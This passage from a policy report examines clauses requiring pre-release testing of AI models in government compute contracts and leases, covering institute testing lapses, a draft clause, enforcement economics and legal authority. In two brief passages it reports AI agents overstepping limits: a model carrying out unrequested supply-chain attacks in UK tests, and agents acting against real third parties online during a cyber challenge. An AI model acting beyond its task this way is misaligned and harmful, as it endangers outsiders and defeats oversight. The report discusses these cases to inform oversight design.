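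The British institute got a very different result when it tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block misuse, switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

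The two sets of results can both be accurate, because they come from different environments. Socket judges that OpenAI's tests support the claim that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tried, but do not establish that it will stay within its task everywhere. The British result revealed a weakness that OpenAI's published tests had given no reason to expect, and that a developer choosing its own tests could easily have missed. However, it does not describe the product customers received, which has its classifiers on.

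OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but the institute did not publish its findings until 28 September. OpenAI may well have seen them earlier, as intended under the arrangements. *Path to Astra* mentions external red-teaming in general terms, but it names neither institute and does not say when outsiders received the model.

### Where developers fell short

In most of the documented lapses, developers gave testers too little access or gave it too late. Anthropic gave outside testers less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI supplied a faulty version of o1, but neither company broke a published term.

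Documents can also be incomplete. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, critics pointed out that the system card covered only the "Thinking" version and not the Pro version. For GPT-5, OpenAI had run biological tests on the Pro version because extra computing at the time of answering can improve a model's performance. It may have run similar tests on GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lapse was in testing or only in reporting.

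The shortage of confirmed refusals is weak evidence that developers always agree to testing, because outright refusals are the hardest failure to document. A refused test might leave only an unanswered email, whereas a completed one usually leaves a report or at least a sentence in a system card. The published arrangements do not require the institutes to list the models they have asked to test, and an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason not to complain in public. A developer can also avoid refusing openly by offering too little time, such as four days when the testers want thirty.

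Some evidence suggests that developers make real use of the access they do give. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered. Neither document lists any from the American institute.

### Where governments fell short

Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain that difference. Transformer describes the American institute's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. But the British institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding. Transformer's figure for the American budget includes a temporary loan. The American institute also had to work through considerable political disruption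 in 2026.

In April, the White House removed the institute's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to the company was part of the reason. Chris Fall then led the institute for a few months before resigning. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, which carries an Associated Press (AP) report, says the head of NIST has been acting director since then. A developer deciding in 2026 how much confidential information to share had to consider that the person making promises about it might soon leave.

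In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a section of its website about the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST had also sent the announcement in an email bulletin, so its text survived. The deletion did not end the agreements, but it made them harder for outsiders to discover.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to stop publishing. Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as a pause while the administration carried out that month's executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The institute could still test models and share the results within government. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that the institute was already doing. A week before the instruction to stop publishing, OpenAI had asked for the institute to be strengthened.

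There are good reasons to withhold some findings. A detailed account of how a model breaks into systems could help attackers, and the British institute kept its biology results private in 2024. But those reasons don't explain stopping every public report. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on 26 June to ask that the institute be free to publish "to the extent possible". He supported the administration's efforts to protect infrastructure, and argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Even if the instruction was only a pause, it lasted for months, since AP reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

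The White House planned to discuss its voluntary testing framework with industry on 4 August, according to CBS News, but the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News later reported. The public therefore had no agreed standard for judging whether a developer was taking part properly.

The AP report on the institute's informal reporting line to the White House appeared on 8 November, and PBS News also carried it as *AP sources* (2026). Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told AP that officials might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. AP reported no case of officials changing a finding, so the concern is about what the arrangement makes possible. The White House did not answer AP's specific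 questions about the institute.

Officials can also receive test results and still decide on other grounds. Transformer reports that the American institute seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos shortly before the government restricted the model under export controls, and that Fall met Anthropic and administration officials. But the evaluations appear to have had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a struggle between the president's advisers. If so, a better test would not have made much difference.

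The most serious lapse by Britain's AI Security Institute came in July 2026, when it set AI agents a cyber challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later published an account. OpenAI says the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack and named some systems that were off limits.

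This matters for a compute contract because thorough testing involves giving testers models with their protections removed. A developer legally required to do so will want to know who pays if a tester's experiment damages a third party's computers.

### Which failures could a testing clause address?

These lapses fall into three groups: a developer refuses access, a developer gives access that is too late or too limited, or a government fails to use or publish what it learns. A testing clause could help most with refusals, which would become breaches of contract. It would also help expose them, since the state would have to record each request and reply to enforce its rights.

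Late or limited access is harder to deal with, because a clause only helps if it is detailed enough. A contract that required "access to o1 before release" would have allowed OpenAI to deliver the same faulty version it delivered. To prevent this, the contract would need to require a working model close to the one customers will get, a minimum number of days for testing, and extra time if the developer's mistakes cause testers to lose some of those days.

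A clause could do much less about the third kind of failure. Suppose a developer delivers a working model on 1 March, 30 days before release, as its contract requires. The institute has no director and too few staff, so it completes two of its eight planned tests and sends the developer nothing. The developer has done everything it promised, so it can release the model on 31 March, and the state has no one to sue because its own institute failed to finish the tests.

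The contract could also place duties on the state, such as starting the tests within five days and returning the results a week before release. A developer might want to enforce these duties, since it benefits from expert feedback and OpenAI has publicly asked for a stronger institute. But a developer would seldom go to court to make a government publish unflattering results about its own model, and the two parties could agree to drop a duty to publish at any time. The public loses most when results go unpublished, but it would normally have no right to enforce the contract.

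An administration that can order its institute to stop publishing can also instruct the officials who manage its compute contracts to stop asking for tests. Legislation could offer more protection. Transformer describes a bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write the American institute's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the institute harder to sideline, but the bill would not oblige anyone to act on its findings.

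The most visible American failures of 2026 were the government's own, so a testing clause adopted in Washington that year would not have fixed most of them. Such a clause looks more useful in Britain. The British institute still publishes some of its results and developers cite its discoveries, so giving it more days to test or a better version of a model would be more likely to produce findings that somebody uses.

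## What would a testing clause in a compute contract say?

To avoid the failures of the voluntary system, a testing clause would have to specify which models it covers, how much time testers get, what the government must do in return and what happens after a breach. The hypothetical clause below shows one way to do this in a contract between a state and a developer.

1. This clause covers any model that the developer trains wholly or partly with the supplied compute. A new version counts as a new model if it is materially more capable than the last version the institute tested.
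2. The developer must give the institute 40 business days' notice before it releases a covered model to anyone outside the company other than a tester.
3. At least 20 business days before that release, the developer must give the institute access to a working version close to the one it plans to release, a version with the fewest safeguards, and the documents listed in a schedule. It must also name an engineer to answer the testers' questions.
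4. If a fault on the developer's side stops the tests, the developer must add the lost days to the testing window.
5. The institute must start within five business days and send the developer its findings at least five business days before the window closes. The developer may release the model once the window closes, whatever the findings and whether or not the institute has finished.
6. The institute may use the model and documents only to assess the risks listed in a schedule, and may share its findings only with the bodies listed there. It must delete the developer's material within 60 days of finishing. It may publish a summary after release, once the developer has had ten business days to point out trade secrets and dangerous details.
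7. The state must pay, up to a fixed limit, for damage that the institute's tests cause to third parties.
8. The developer must impose the same duties on any affiliate or partner that trains or releases a covered model.
9. These duties continue for two years after the developer uses the last of the compute.
10. The state will hold back 40% of the compute until the institute has had the first covered model for the full window. If the developer releases a covered model in breach of this clause, the state may suspend supply, recover the value of the compute already used, claim compensation for further loss, and refuse the developer new compute for two years.

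The parties can negotiate the numbers, but two choices affect almost everything else. The first is which models the clause covers. Covering only models trained with public compute is easy to justify, but a developer can easily avoid the clause by training elsewhere. Covering all of a developer's models closes that gap but requires far more of the developer in return for the same chips. The second is whether the developer can release a model once the testing period ends (an information clause) or must wait for the institute's consent (an approval clause).

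The draft uses the narrower option both times. Approval would require the institute to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, which the British institute has said is not its role.

### The ARIA agreement

The US government has a standard contract for a different kind of AI test. NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement* is a six-page form for developers who submit chatbots to the research programme ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). NIST checks that the chatbot works as its developer claims, tries to provoke bad behaviour, and watches ordinary people use it. The scenarios are mild, such as "TV Spoilers" and "Meal Planner".

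Unlike the memoranda, the ARIA form reads as a contract. Each side makes promises in exchange for the other's, and disputes go to the federal district courts. However, the developer gives no warranty about anything it supplies, and either side can leave on 30 days' notice, so in practice the form may not bind a developer much more than a memorandum would.

The form also prevents the state from treating an ARIA test as proof of compliance, which a compute contract would need it to do. It specifies in three places that ARIA does not test systems for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes", and checking whether a developer has met a testing duty is oversight. A drafter could delete those words, but some developers may have been willing to take part only because of them. A related term, which bars the developer from claiming government endorsement, is worth keeping because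 a company might otherwise advertise that its model had "passed".

### Which models count

Item 1 covers models trained "wholly or partly" with public compute because developers can split training between sites. If a developer did 95% of the training in its own data centre, the model would still be covered. A minimum share would be a reasonable compromise, but a 5% threshold would encourage developers to stop at 4%. The drafter should also decide whether to include a model that a developer trains on its own chips using data it generated on public chips.

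Updates are harder to deal with. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is similar to one the developer has already assessed and three conditions hold. First, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause serious harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. An update that raised a model's score at finding software flaws from 40% to 60% would probably fail the second condition, so the developer would have to let the institute test the model again.

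Under the Code, companies apply these conditions to their own models. A contract could instead send disputes to an independent assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends something similar for the June executive order, objecting that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do this job because they do not depend on developers' money, though agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step takes time, so a contract would need to set a short deadline for the assessor, perhaps five business days.

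The June order's threshold would be a poor trigger for a public contract. Its benchmarks are classified, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework either. A small developer would accept a duty without being able to find out when it applied. The British AI Security Institute has used a simpler rule, concentrating in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. This rule needs no amendment as the field advances, but a developer can't always predict whether its model will qualify because it doesn't know what its rivals are about to release.

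### Access and the testing window

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels that a schedule to the contract could adopt. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information might suit a significant jump in capability. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a step change, or a case where the decision to release depends on the results. Release would always depend on the results under an approval clause, so a state that wanted a veto would probably need white-box access, the most intrusive level.

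Deeper access brings risks for the developer. Testers may work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Testers who work with several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Leaving the model on the developer's own servers, as ARIA does, can reduce these risks. Charnock and colleagues also recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each tester did, and on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents.

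However, a developer that hosts the tests can watch them. The Code bars companies from storing or analysing test runs without the evaluators' express permission, while the ARIA form lets the developer record the conversations. The Code's rule seems better for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a developer that kept the questions could train its next model to do well on them.

The 20 business days in item 3 also come from the Code. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But a developer may change its model considerably during a longer window. ARIA requires each chatbot to return to the same starting state for as long as the research lasts. A compute contract could likewise freeze the test version and give the institute another five business days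 if the developer makes a material change before release.

Item 5 lets the developer release on schedule even if the institute misses the window. If the window stayed open until the institute finished, a staff shortage could hold up a release for months, and a clause meant only to provide information would in effect give the institute power to block releases. The disadvantage is that a slow institute loses its chance to warn anyone. As a compromise, the contract could let the institute buy a short extension at a fixed daily price, or let the developer hire a private evaluator at the state's expense. Under a related rule in the Code, companies that search early and still can't find a qualified outside evaluator may proceed, but they must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

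### Confidentiality and the use of results

Mondaq advises developers considering the government's voluntary framework to think carefully about what they will hand over, who will receive it, and how the government will protect trade secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The government also has reasons to limit what it holds. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may target federal systems where sensitive model details are concentrated.

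Item 6 therefore limits the purpose, the recipients and the storage. The list of recipients is especially important in the United States because of the informal reporting line that PBS News described. A developer may not want the White House to see its results, while the government may insist on it, so they should settle the question before they sign. The agency that supplies the compute only needs to know whether the developer delivered the right model on time to decide whether to keep supplying chips. The institute could send it a one-page certificate without the findings.

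ARIA's publication rules would be too permissive for tests of dangerous capabilities. NIST may publish anonymised transcripts and share them with other developers in the programme. That is fine for transcripts about meal planning but not for ones with instructions on culturing a pathogen, so the draft allows only a summary. The ARIA form preserves employees' legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. A compute contract should copy this term, since a strict confidentiality clause might otherwise discourage an official from reporting that a superior had altered a finding.

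### The government's own duties

The agency that supplies the compute may not be the one that tests. If an energy department signed the contract for time on its supercomputer, it could not by itself make testers in another department start within five days. The two departments would need their own agreement, and the contract should state what each owes the developer. It should also identify the American institute by its function and add "or any successor", because the institute's name keeps changing.

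If the institute tests a model in a classified setting, the developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read the report. The contract could require an unclassified version with enough detail for them to repair the safeguards.

Item 7 responds to the British institute's July 2026 incident, in which agents being tested acted against outsiders. The ARIA form leaves NIST's liability to existing statutes, including the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars US agencies from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. An unlimited promise to pay for damage would conflict with that law, so the draft sets a fixed limit on the amount.

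### Partners and duration

Item 8 is a flow-down term, which requires the party that signs a contract to put the same duties into its contracts with others. It matters most in a lease of public land, where the tenant may be a data-centre company that never trains a model. Without the term, the testing duty would bind only that company, which would have no models to test. The term also stops a developer from avoiding the clause by moving a model to a subsidiary before release. ARIA applies the same principle to the government, since NIST remains responsible for its obligations even when it delegates work to contractors.

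The testing duties have to last longer than the compute, and a 30-day exit clause like ARIA's would let a developer avoid them. It could use up its compute in May, give notice on 1 June and release an untested model in July. Duties lasting two years would probably cover the first release and several updates. Developers may resist because they would still owe tests long after the compute ran out, so a state that wanted the full two years might have to offer more compute.

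### The timing problem

The state's leverage over a developer shrinks as training uses up the promised compute, before there is a finished model to test. Suppose a state promises a developer $50 million of chip time, and training a model takes $45 million of it. When the model is ready and the testing duty falls due, the state has only $5 million of compute left to withhold.

A simple condition shows when a developer that cares only about money will comply:

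q[(1 − s)V + D + F] ≥ C

Here q is the chance that the state enforces the clause, s is the share of the compute already used, V is the value of all the compute, D is the damages, F is the value of future allocations, and C is the cost of complying. The left side is the developer's expected loss if it breaks the clause. If that loss is smaller than C, the developer is better off releasing the model untested.

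Suppose V is $50 million, s is 0.9, D is zero, F is $10 million, q is 0.5 and C is $12 million. C could be the revenue lost from a four-week delay to a model that would earn $3 million a week. If the state enforced the clause, the developer would lose $5 million of unused compute and $10 million of future allocations. With a 50% chance of enforcement, its expected loss from defaulting is $7.5 million. That is less than the $12 million it would lose by complying, so it defaults.

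If the state holds back 40% of the compute until after the test, s falls to 0.6. The developer now risks $20 million of compute and $10 million of future allocations. Its expected loss is $15 million, so it complies. The table shows this change and several others, each applied separately to the original case.

| Change to the original case | Expected loss from a breach | What the developer does |
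|---|---|---|
| None | $7.5 million | Defaults |
| State holds back 28% of the compute | $12 million | Just complies |
| State holds back 40% | $15 million | Complies |
| Chance of enforcement rises to 80% | $12 million | Just complies |
| Developer forfeits a $9 million deposit | $12 million | Just complies |
| Developer repays the $45 million of compute it has used | $30 million | Complies |

A holdback of 28% would be enough if the state knew all of these numbers. But it would have to guess the cost of complying and what the developer believes about enforcement, so a larger holdback would give it a margin for error.

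V should measure what the compute is worth to the developer beyond what the developer pays for it. If the state gives the chips away, V is their full value. But if the developer pays the market price and could rent the same chips elsewhere, it loses almost nothing when the state cuts it off, and a holdback has little effect.

A holdback is a form of staged release, in which the state supplies compute in instalments and makes each instalment conditional on completing some step. In the example, the developer needs $45 million of chip time to finish the model, but 60% of the $50 million package is only $30 million. To hold back 40%, the state would have to increase the package to $75 million. A $59 million package would be just enough to make the developer comply, because the state could withhold $14 million. The developer must also have a use for the held-back compute after the test, such as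 running the model for customers or training the next one.

The state could instead tie instalments to tests of checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of the model from during training. Charnock and colleagues include access to checkpoints among the kinds of access that evaluators could receive. The developer would then owe each test while it still needed more chips. But a checkpoint may be much weaker than the finished model, particularly if the developer adds tools and further training at the end, so these tests could not replace the final one.

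Deposits avoid the need for extra compute. The developer pays a sum at the start and gets it back after the test. If the state kept the money, the developer would have to sue to recover it, so the chance of losing the deposit may be higher than the general chance of enforcement. If the developer thought it had a 90% chance of losing the deposit, while the other chances stayed at 50%, a $5 million deposit would be enough instead of $9 million. The amount lost can also depend on the size of the breach. With a $10 million deposit and a charge of $500,000 for each missing day of a 20-day window, a developer that delivered its model two days late would lose $1 million. But a university or start-up may not have $10 million to set aside.

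Repayment offsets the timing problem most directly. If the developer has to repay everything it has used, D equals sV. The used and unused compute then add up to V, so the condition becomes q(V + F) ≥ C and the share already used no longer matters. In the example, the developer would comply even if it thought the chance of enforcement was only 20%. However, the state may have to go to court for the money, and a company that has spent everything on a failed model can't repay $45 million. Courts may also refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, although repayment of a benefit the developer received is probably easier to defend than an arbitrary fine.

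The state can also reduce the cost of complying. Developers run their own tests before release, and if two of the institute's four weeks overlap with those tests, the delay costs $6 million instead of $12 million. The developer would then comply in the original case, even with no holdback or deposit. This is a good reason for the long notice period in item 2, which gives both sides time to plan the tests together.

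### Does the government have the authority?

An American agency can only use powers that Congress has given it. The ARIA form begins by citing the statutes under which NIST makes the agreement. Those statutes may support NIST's power to receive a model for research, but an agency that made testing a condition of receiving chips would need its own legal basis, usually in the law that created or funded the compute programme. A testing clause has a reasonable legal basis if that law lets the agency set terms for using the compute, but it is open to legal challenge if the law lists the permitted terms and leaves out testing. British ministers generally have wider freedom to make contracts, although courts can review how they use it.

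Even an agency with power to set terms faces limits on conditions that have little to do with the benefit it provides. Governments can usually control how recipients use public resources, but courts tend to be more suspicious of conditions on how recipients use their own. A duty to test models trained on public chips is closely related to the benefit, so it is easier to defend than a duty to test every model the company makes, particularly if the public chips supplied only 2% of its compute. An agency could argue that a developer's models share methods and data, so helping with one helps with all of them, but the narrower clause makes that argument unnecessary. The agency should also set out the condition before the developer accepts the compute, because adding it later would normally require the developer's agreement.

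The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), says that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing. This prevents an American agency from using that section as its authority for a licence, but it does not forbid what another law authorises. A later section adds that nothing in the order impairs the authority that the law gives to agencies. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* calls the disclaimer a legally effective "ban on mandatory AI preclearance", which seems too broad.

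An agency could therefore probably include a testing clause under its existing powers, as long as it did not cite the order as their source. A developer challenging the clause could not rely on the order alone, because the order creates no enforceable rights. The developer would have to argue that the agency lacked power under the relevant statute.

The case for a testing clause is strongest if the clause requires only information and the developer can get compute elsewhere. The developer can then refuse the contract and still release its models, so the clause does not impose a licence. A clause that requires approval before release looks much more like preclearance, especially if the state controls the only power supply large enough for the developer's next data centre. Even if the law allows a clause, agency heads may decline to write it because they answer to a president whose order chose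 a voluntary system.

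## Who has attached such terms to compute, and which developers would they reach?

The US government came close to adopting a testing clause in January 2025, when President Joe Biden told two departments to attach one to leases of federal land for data centres. In the private sector, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a safety review within their compute partnership, and Microsoft reportedly bypassed it in 2022. How many developers such terms could reach depends on what the state supplies. The largest developers have outgrown public supercomputers, but they still need land and electricity, and some rent chips from commercial clouds.

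### Executive Order 14141

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the defence and energy secretaries to look for at least three sites each that companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers", meaning data centres that could produce models roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art. The companies would own the buildings, pay market rent for the land, and aim to have everything running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

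The order listed terms that the secretaries had to include in the leases, as far as their legal powers and the public interest allowed. One term required any company that owned or operated a frontier data centre to "sign a memorandum of understanding" with the commerce secretary, acting through US AISI. The memorandum was meant "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models, so that the institute could assess national security risks and other significant risks.

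A White House fact sheet, archived by The American Presidency Project, called the lease terms "contractual obligations" that would hold developers accountable. A leaseholder that refused to sign the memorandum would indeed have broken its lease. But if the memorandum had been as loose as those of 2024, a leaseholder could have signed it, declined every later request for a model, and arguably still complied. The government might have replied that a duty to sign something "to facilitate" evaluations implies a duty to cooperate with them. A court would then have had to decide how much cooperation was enough, because the order did not specify the number of days or the depth of access.

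Another term was firmer in that a company couldn't meet it with a signature alone. It required owners and operators to work with the government on "regularly recurring assessments" of the national security implications of models developed on federal sites. However, the order qualified this duty with "as appropriate", and neither term required an assessment before release.

| | Memorandum term in Executive Order 14141 | Draft clause in the previous section |
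|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", or in the course of work there | Any that the developer trains wholly or partly with the supplied compute |
| Who owes the duty | Owners and operators of frontier data centres | The developer, and any affiliate or partner that trains or releases the model |
| What they must do | Sign a memorandum | Hand over two versions of the model and documents, and name an engineer |
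| Deadline | None for evaluations | 20 business days before release |

Biden's order covered more models than the draft clause does. Suppose a developer trains a model in its own data centre in Texas and then serves customers from a federal site. The order's term would apply because the model runs at the site, but the draft clause would not, because the developer didn't use public compute for training. The order's wording therefore largely removes the incentive to train elsewhere, at least for a developer that wants to use the site.

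The order allowed one company to own a data centre and another to operate it, and let both bring in partners. But if a property company owned and ran the building and rented space to a developer, only the property company would have had to sign the memorandum. To reach the developer, the term needed a flow-down duty like the one in item 8 of the draft.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Energy Department did not invite proposals for its current sites until September, so the memorandum term probably never bound anyone there.

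### What federal leases ask for now

The day after the revocation, Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced four sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a summary of the four invitations for proposals by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes leases that leave almost all the work and cost to the company. The company takes the land as it is, arranges its own grid connection, obtains the permits and eventually clears the site. The leases' stated purpose covers servers, cooling, power lines and restoration of the land.

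The summary doesn't mention model testing, and neither does the department's own announcement for Oak Ridge, *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). According to the announcement, officials will judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for meeting regulatory requirements. Based on these two accounts, the leases require companies to comply with existing law and look after the site, but a tenant could train any model there without showing it to the institute.

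The federal government can set demanding terms when it leases land. In November 2026 the US Army opened nine bases to data-centre builders. Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, reports that a builder must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. This condition is expensive, but it is easier to justify than a testing clause because it benefits the base itself.

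In *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands*, the research organisation RAND recommends that agencies ask companies bidding for federal land how they will meet the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise that data centres' energy costs will not raise consumers' electricity rates. An agency could ask bidders for a testing plan in the same way. If it then copied the winning plan into the lease, the plan would bind the company, and the agency would not have to draft the technical details itself. Bidders would have a reason to promise more than their rivals, but they might also promise more than they could deliver.

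The Energy Department still has time to add terms to at least one of the leases. In July 2026 its National Nuclear Security Administration chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River. This was not a final award, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. The department would have to base a testing clause on its leasing laws, which according to Perkins Coie include the Atomic Energy Act and, for Paducah, a law on unneeded property at facilities due to close. Congress did not write either law with AI models in mind.

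The Trump administration could attach a testing condition to other benefits. The order that revoked Biden's, reproduced in Secure the Grid's *Exhibit N EO 14318* (2026), tells the commerce secretary to launch financial support for qualifying projects. The support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. If the law behind a loan allowed it, the Commerce Department could make a testing clause a condition of the loan and run the tests itself, because it houses the American institute.

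Moving the institute could do something similar for leases. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered putting it in another department, such as Energy, which has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The department that leased the land would then also employ the testers, so it could promise a developer that testing would start on time.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

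OpenAI developed its frontier models on Microsoft's supercomputers, and the two companies agreed on a review before release. Microsoft described their joint Deployment Safety Board in a paper for the 2023 Bletchley summit. The companies had established the board's processes in 2021. They set capability thresholds in advance, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of any product that used the model. The companies had put several frontier models through the joint process, including GPT-4.

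The board's trigger was more definite than anything in the public texts of the government's agreements, since the companies had fixed the thresholds before they knew which models would reach them. But the board was less independent than a government institute, because both companies stood to earn money from a release and outsiders took part only when the companies thought it appropriate. Microsoft's paper presents the board as a joint process and does not mention a penalty for skipping it, so using the board may never have been a contractual duty.

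Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had advised against it. The claim comes from a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 and based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation. The blogger thezvi mentions a separate confirmation of the story in *OpenAI #16*.

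Other accounts support the central claim but differ on the details. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the Indian test. It says he also told them that the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM* reports that a former director, McCauley, testified about a launch in India at a trial in 2026. In this version, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which came out a year later, and Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had said it could launch without the board's review. The Next Web may have merged two incidents, or McCauley may have been describing another one.

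If the main account is right, Microsoft broke the rule, and OpenAI could hardly have enforced it by withholding compute that Microsoft itself supplied. None of these reports describes a penalty under the partnership. The consequences seem to have come inside OpenAI, where the incident added to the directors' distrust of Altman before they removed him in November 2023. The usual assumption behind a testing clause is that the supplier wants the test and the developer might avoid it, but this can be wrong when the supplier also sells the model.

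It is unclear whether the board still operates. The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) described as building on the existing partnership. It contained a different kind of outside check, in which an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches people at most tasks (Microsoft, 2025). Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research depended on the panel's decision.

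Six months later the companies dropped the AGI clause. TechYes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026) reports that they also agreed to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. This matters for any safety review that depends on Microsoft's role as a supplier, because a customer that can take its model to Amazon or Google has less reason to accept Microsoft's conditions.

### Who would sign a clause on public machines?

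A public supercomputer can train a useful model, but it can no longer train a leading one in a reasonable time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations and that a training run in 2030 might take 2 × 10²⁹. Governments have used 10²⁶ calculations as a threshold for extra scrutiny.

A public machine with 5,000 chips, roughly the size of Britain's Isambard-AI, would perform 2 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations a second. This assumes 400 trillion per chip, which is realistic for an Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023. Researchers have to share such machines, so the last column shows how long a developer would need with a tenth of the chips.

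| Training run | Calculations | Whole machine | A tenth of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10²¹ | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 116 days | 3 years |
| Threshold for extra scrutiny | 10²⁶ | 19 months | 16 years |
| Possible run in 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 3,200 years | 32,000 years |

A government could therefore help a newcomer match GPT-4 by giving that developer every chip in this machine for four months. Newer chips would shorten the times, but private developers also buy newer chips.

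Most developers that have trained well-known models on public supercomputers did not sign the Seoul commitments. The non-signatories include BigScience, an international group of researchers that trained BLOOM on France's Jean Zay supercomputer in 2022, and the Swiss universities that trained Apertus on the Alps supercomputer in 2025. Mistral AI, which did sign, thanked the operators of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer when it released its first model in 2023. Another signatory, Naver, was among the first five teams in South Korea's sovereign model project, which provides domestic developers with chips.

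A clause on public machines would therefore mainly bring in newcomers, along with one or two signatories from outside the United States. This has some value because a small developer may have no other contact with an institute. But most models from these machines would be years behind the leading models. If a clause entitled each one to 20 days of testing, the British institute could spend much of its time on models it would otherwise ignore.

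The clause could matter more for two kinds of model. A specialised model trained on biological data might be dangerous at a fraction of GPT-4's size. A developer could also take a powerful model that anyone can download and train it further, perhaps removing its safeguards. That takes far less compute than training a model from scratch, so 5,000 chips would be plenty. A clause that covered only large training runs would miss both, so a sensible drafter would let the institute select models by what they can do.

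### Who would sign a clause in a land lease?

The data centres planned for federal land are much larger. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the 1-gigawatt site at Savannah River could run about 670,000 of them. On the same assumptions as in the table, they could repeat GPT-4's training run in 21 hours. The Paducah campus would be larger, at 1.8 gigawatts. Belfield expects that the biggest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, which he notes would put it beyond any academic group or start-up. Only the largest developers and their partners are likely to fill sites like these.

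However, they would not necessarily sign the leases. Amentum is an engineering contractor. The Energy Department's choice for Paducah is Brookfield, an investment firm, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). Neither company is a Seoul signatory or has a testing agreement. Brookfield was still discussing the use of the space with commercial partners in July 2026. A testing clause would reach none of the developers the institutes want to test if it bound only the leaseholder, but it might reach several if Brookfield had to pass it on to its tenants.

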